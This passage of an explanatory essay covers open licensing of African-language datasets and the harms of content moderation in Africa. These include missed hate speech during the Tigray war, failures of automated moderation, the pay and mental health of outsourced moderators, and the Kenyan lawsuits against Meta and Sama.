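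The team released Swivuriso under the CC BY 4.0 licence, which lets anyone use the data for any purpose, including commercial ones, if they credit the source. A separate statement tells users not to clone the speakers' voices, but because the licence permits any purpose, this may be only a request. A speaker who later regretted taking part could also do little about copies already downloaded.

Okorie, who co-designed NOODL, and Marivate, who co-founded Lelapa AI, both worked on Swivuriso. The team says it chose an open licence because it wanted openness, but concedes that standard licences can undermine community ownership. If people so close to the alternatives chose an open licence for their largest dataset, the case for openness must have some merit.

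### Would stricter licences help?

One reason for openness is that restrictions can hinder African researchers too. Okorie and Omino write that users in Africa and other developing countries may sell products based on NOODL data only outside those countries. On that reading, a Kenyan start-up could not use NOODL data to build a voice assistant in Dholuo, a major Kenyan language, and sell it in Kenya. Tarkowski, however, finds no general restriction on commercial use in the licence.

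Licences can also conflict. NOODL and the non-commercial part of Esethu both require adaptations to carry the same licence as the original, so a researcher who merged a dataset under one with a dataset under the other could not satisfy both. *Open but Incompatible* (Van Gassen, 2026) analyses the compatibility of licences for African-language data and offers a checklist to use before annotation. Okorie and Omino accept that another licence may add to the confusion and call for better guidance and compatibility tools.

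A better reply to this objection is that some data are never released without a suitable licence. Rajab and colleagues cite a project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect of Oshiwambo, with English translations. Its creators could not release them because there was no African-centred licence that would have benefited the people who made the data. A restrictive licence would have increased access by allowing the creators to release the sentences.

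It is also unclear who can speak for a language. At Maseno University in Kenya, people who had helped create a Dholuo speech dataset held workshops on how to share it and chose NOODL. This gave them a real say, but most of the language's roughly 5 million speakers had no part in the decision. Sesotho has speakers in both South Africa and Lesotho, so a South African group could not easily claim to represent them all.

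In IGF's *New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* (2025), a panel transcript, Omino distinguishes the people who speak a language from the developers who collect data in it, and wants the speakers to decide what benefit they receive. Yet in *Ethical Sourcing of African Language Data* she says that a large company must negotiate with the developers. Deshni Govender, another speaker on the IGF panel, warns that extractive practices also occur within African countries, disguised as open collaboration.

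Omino proposes consulting the community before asking individuals, and letting it veto harmful uses. She reports that communities she has spoken to want something lasting that everyone can share, which royalties don't quite provide. Community consultation and a veto would address the harms to whole groups that individual consent misses, but someone would still have to choose whom to consult and settle disagreements. Tarkowski also points out that the text of NOODL does not require a community decision.

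Enforcement is even harder. Okorie and Omino concede that once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, let alone act against them. Because AI companies disclose so little, a Kenyan university would also struggle to prove that a model was trained on its recordings. Okorie and Omino want governments to set and enforce a standard for how AI developers use other people's data. That would take the burden off small dataset owners, but few African governments have yet backed their AI plans with laws and budgets.

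Owners can act sooner by controlling who receives the data. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, lets owners require and record requests for access, much as DAIR does with its form. Owners then know whom they gave the data to, though recipients can still pass it on.

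## How do content moderation and data work affect Africans?

Moorosi does not appear to have spoken publicly about content moderation or moderators specifically. Her closest remark is her call in Kigali for labour protections in national AI strategies. The evidence on these subjects comes from other researchers, including some of her colleagues at DAIR, and does not show what she thinks.

Platforms such as Facebook and TikTok use software and people to moderate posts. African users suffer when these platforms leave up a threat or remove a harmless post. African workers do much of the reviewing, usually for firms that the platforms hire.

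The harm to users can be deadly. In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) describes the killing of Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, during the 2020–2022 war between Ethiopia's government and forces from the northern region of Tigray. A widely shared Facebook post said he was Tigrayan and accused him of ties to the region's main political party, the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF). Commenters called him a snake and urged others to act quickly. Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home from his university and shot him.

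### Why fluent speakers missed dangerous posts

The war killed an estimated 600,000 to 800,000 people, according to DAIR's *Effective Moderation of Social Media to Curb Genocidal Content*. *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*, a 2025 paper by a team including DAIR's Nuredin Ali and Timnit Gebru, examines what people need to know to recognise dangerous posts about the war.

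The team used keywords to collect 5.5 million posts from Twitter, now X. Seven experts fluent in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English then labelled 340 of the posts over four months. The group included journalists, activists and a former content moderator. They followed rules based on X's policies and, to limit their distress, reviewed 55 posts a week in no more than an hour (Iyer, 2025, *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*).

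The experts at first disagreed on 71% of posts, and they still disagreed on 40% after five meetings to discuss their differences. One post read "Clean the cockroaches" in Amharic. Anyone fluent in Amharic could translate it, but a reader had to know that the government and its allies regularly called Tigrayans cockroaches to see it as a call to kill people. Living in the region was no substitute for having watched how people used the platform. An expert who had been in Tigray during the wartime communications blackout missed the reference. Another, who lived abroad and had been archiving harmful posts, caught it at once, as allAfrica's *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War* recounts.

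Dialect and politics made other posts ambiguous. "Woyane" means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya, but Eritreans use it for the TPLF. During the war, the government and its allies used the Amharic equivalent to imply that all Tigrayans belonged to the party. Ali (2026) points out in *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* that whether the word refers to the party or to Tigrayans in general can decide whether a post stays up, because platforms may protect an ethnic group more strongly than a political party.

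The team also interviewed 15 commercial moderators, whose employer settled disagreements by majority vote. When the researchers tested majority voting on their own posts, 51% of the labels differed from those the experts reached by discussion. A weakness of voting is that, in an ethnic conflict, moderators from the largest group can outvote the people a post threatens.

Greater agreement does not prove the final labels were right, because a confident member can win over a group and nobody had an independent set of correct answers to check against. The sample was also small and concerned a single war. The case against relying on fluency is stronger than the case for discussion, because the experts could identify the facts some of them had lacked.

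### How automated moderation goes wrong

Moderation software has the same difficulties and less information about context. Internal documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen indicate that Facebook's systems for detecting harmful content supported only two of Ethiopia's roughly 100 languages. Even Tigrinya, with about 10 million speakers, has few datasets or tools for this purpose, according to *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings* (2025).

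For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts who worked on detecting harmful content or building language tools, mainly for Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic (spoken in North Africa) and Quechua (spoken in the Andes). They found problems at every stage of this work.

To build a moderation model, developers first collect posts. A Tanzanian professor recalled that people stirring up violence around Kenya's 2007–08 election used the word *madoadoa* ("spots"), but in 2022 they borrowed a phrase from a popular song. A model trained on the old vocabulary would miss the new phrase. Researchers outside the platforms could not get the posts they needed to follow such changes. TikTok, for example, limited its research access to the United States and Europe.

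One company assigned Kenyan moderators to label posts in Swahili dialects they did not understand, partly because its language identification software was too poor to send posts to the right person. A model trained on labels from people who misread a dialect repeats their mistakes.

Next, a tokenizer splits the text into pieces, and other software may reduce words to their roots. The Swahili word in the hashtag #TupataneTuesday has three parts, meaning "we", "meet" and "each other". A tokenizer designed for English may split it in the wrong places, and the English word beside it makes the language harder to identify. One tool reduced a Tamil word for nipples, which is common in sexual harassment, to the word for "sprout", so the model ignored it.

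During training, the model learns which patterns tend to go with harmful posts. The phrase "Allahu Akbar" ("God is great") appears in Western news mostly in reports of terrorism, so a model trained on that news can treat an ordinary expression of joy or grief as extremism. Training also usually requires one label per post, even when speakers from different regions correctly interpret the same words differently.

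Finally, the platform decides which posts to remove. A model typically scores each post, and the platform removes those above a cutoff it has set or sends them to a person to review. A Kenyan researcher's complaint about Perspective, a Google tool that scores how toxic a text is, shows how these scores can be too low or too high. Calling someone "dawg" is friendly in the United States but disrespectful in Kenya, so the tool can let an insult through. Calling someone fat can be a compliment in Kenya, but the tool applies the American meaning and marks it as abuse.

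A model can have high overall accuracy even when it misses many harmful posts and many of its removals are mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 Swahili posts are harmful, and a model removes 600 of them along with 400 harmless ones. It classifies 99.2% of all posts correctly, but it leaves up 40% of the harmful ones, and 40% of the posts it removes are harmless. Lowering the cutoff for removal would catch more harmful posts but also remove more harmless ones. Shahid and colleagues therefore want platforms to report recall (the share of harmful posts that the system catches) and precision (the share of flagged posts that are harmful) for each language.

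Their study does not measure how often any of this happens. The experts spoke mostly about models such as Google's mBERT, which are much weaker than today's. Gemini 1.5 Pro corrected its mistake about the Yoruba tweet after being given only five labelled examples, so some of these failures are probably now easy to fix once someone notices them.

### Who reviews the posts?

People working at the platforms stressed to Shahid and colleagues that automated removal can spare people from watching violent videos. But these systems learn from human decisions, and people still handle the difficult cases.

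Platforms usually hire moderators through outsourcing firms. Sama, a San Francisco company, began moderating Facebook posts for sub-Saharan Africa in 2019 and brought workers from several countries to Nairobi. The same firms often label training data. CBS News describes Kenyan workers who spent eight hours a day drawing boxes around objects in photos and videos to train AI to recognise them. Other Sama employees classified disturbing text to make ChatGPT safer, and a *Time* investigation found that they earned less than $2 an hour.

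*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) identified 17 data labour firms. Ten had active operations in Africa, spread over 43 of its 55 countries, and six of the 17 had their headquarters there. Five of the study's eight authors belong to the African Content Moderators Union and used to do this work. They helped write a questionnaire, which the union sent through its network, and 81 people replied.

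Of the 58 who answered the question about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of about $590. The paper's figure is 42, which apparently leaves out the five people who earned less than $100. More than a third of those who described their contracts had no contract or one shorter than three months. Of the 63 who reported problems, 54 mentioned high emotional stress and 52 feared reprisals for speaking up.

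Pidoux and colleagues do not claim their sample is representative. Most respondents were unemployed former workers, nearly all those who gave a location were in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama. People with a grievance are also more likely to answer a union's questionnaire. The figures are better evidence about former Sama staff in Nairobi than about data work across 43 countries.

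### Secrecy and psychological harm

Workers sign agreements not to discuss their clients or what they see, often without receiving a copy. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) found a way for workers to obtain these documents using European data protection law. The law lets people request the personal data that an organisation holds about them, and it can cover workers outside Europe if their employer operates in Europe or sends their data through it. Moderators in Kenya and Nigeria used it to get contracts and secrecy agreements that their employers had never given them. With a copy of the contract, a worker who wants to challenge a dismissal can check what it promised.

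Ali also led a study of moderators' mental health, *Beyond Content Exposure*, published under his full name (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The team surveyed 134 current and former moderators and interviewed 15 of them. They measured distress with CORE-10, which asks ten questions about the past week. The general population averages 9.9, and a score above 20 indicates moderate-to-severe distress.

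| Group | Average CORE-10 score |
|---|---|
| General population | 9.9 |
| Moderators in a survey of other regions | 10.7 |
| African moderators, all | 21.9 |
| Current TikTok moderators in Africa | 17.2 |
| Former TikTok moderators in Africa | 21.1 |

The gap in distress scores between African moderators and those elsewhere is large, but it may partly reflect who took part. The researchers recruited through online groups of moderators, and 62% of respondents no longer did the work. Former moderators who had found other jobs scored about four points lower than those who hadn't, so unemployment may account for some of the distress. But current TikTok moderators, who all had jobs, also scored well above the average in other regions.

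The interviews suggest that working conditions add to the effect of the content. Some moderators had applied for jobs advertised as translation or customer service and learned what the work was only when training began. Many had moved to another country, where their employers let their work permits expire, leaving them afraid of the police and unable to visit their families safely. Even workers with contracts often cannot take days off without risking their jobs, according to Fairwork's *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025).

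### The Kenyan court cases

Two sets of cases in Kenya test whether Meta, which owns Facebook, is responsible for these harms. In December 2022, Meareg's son Abrham, the Ethiopian legal adviser Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation, filed a petition alleging that Meta's algorithms amplified hatred during the Tigray war. Meta replied that it was not registered in Kenya and that Facebook's terms required users to sue in the United States. The High Court rejected these arguments because moderators at a centre in Nairobi were reviewing Facebook posts when the petition was filed.

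That ruling settles only where the case can be heard. The court scheduled a hearing for 12 November 2026, four years after the petitioners filed, on whether they could add new evidence. If they win the case, a platform that outsources moderation to an African country could be held responsible there for what it leaves online.

The other cases concern the moderators themselves. The dispute began when Daniel Motaung, a South African working for Sama in Nairobi, led a protest over pay and tried to form a union. Sama dismissed him, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inside the hidden battles of Africa's gig workers*, and its remaining Facebook moderators faced redundancy in January 2023. A group of 185 former moderators is suing Sama and Meta, one of them writes in *I was a content moderator for Facebook*, a *Guardian* article copied by News Sniffer. Thirty former moderators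 have also brought a claim for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings (roughly $28 million), according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. The dispute continued in mid-November 2026, when Ngugi (2026) reported new demands on Meta in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

### How have the companies replied?

Meta has said it requires its partners to provide "industry-leading conditions", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report alleges that big tech companies tend to be secretive*. Outside assessments of Sama make this hard to accept. Fairwork, a research project that scores employers on pay, contracts and management, initially found that Sama met none of its standards. Evidently in response to this scrutiny, Sama made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but it fell back to 3 in the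 next assessment.

Meta also says it invests heavily in moderation and works with local partners who report dangerous posts. Some of its Ethiopian partners told journalists that the company was slow to act on their reports. X did not respond to the findings on Tigray, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social media platforms "failed to adequately moderate genocidal content" during Tigray war*.

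Another argument for the industry is that it provides jobs where there are too few. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government wants these jobs so much that it has effectively taken Meta's side. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama said it had tried to persuade the client to keep the work there. Workers have reason to fear that demands for better conditions will drive clients away. The moderators in the union want fair pay, proper contracts and psychological support, but do not object to the work itself. A country that insists on these conditions by itself runs a bigger risk of losing clients than several countries that do so together.

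### Is careful moderation too slow?

One objection to the Tigray team's method is that no platform could use it on millions of posts. At 55 posts a week, the seven experts would have needed more than 1,900 years to review all 5.5 million posts. Commercial moderators may handle 1,000 cases in a shift, according to Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*.

Discussion takes up most of the extra time. The experts labelled about one post a minute, while a moderator with 1,000 cases in an eight-hour shift has under 30 seconds for each. A platform could therefore hold meetings only for posts that are spreading fast or that divide its moderators. Once a group has worked out what "cockroaches" means in a particular war, the platform can add the term to its rules and software and apply the decision to thousands of posts. In Meareg's case, three weeks passed between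 the first post and the killing, so even a discussion lasting several days could have ended in time.

This would work less well when slang changes quickly, and the remaining 40% disagreement means someone would still have to make the final decision. Employers would also have to stop punishing moderators for hesitating. Kenyan moderators can lose pay for missing their targets even when a post is complex or unclear, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators*.

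JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, assigns moderators to content in their native languages, so this approach is evidently possible. It should keep platforms from giving moderators dialects they cannot read. But JamiiForums is far smaller than Facebook, and the practice alone is not evidence that its moderators make fewer errors. Native fluency also would not have been enough to recognise the cockroach post. Even if Meta did the same for Tigrinya, it would still need moderators who follow the conflict online and have time to consult each other.
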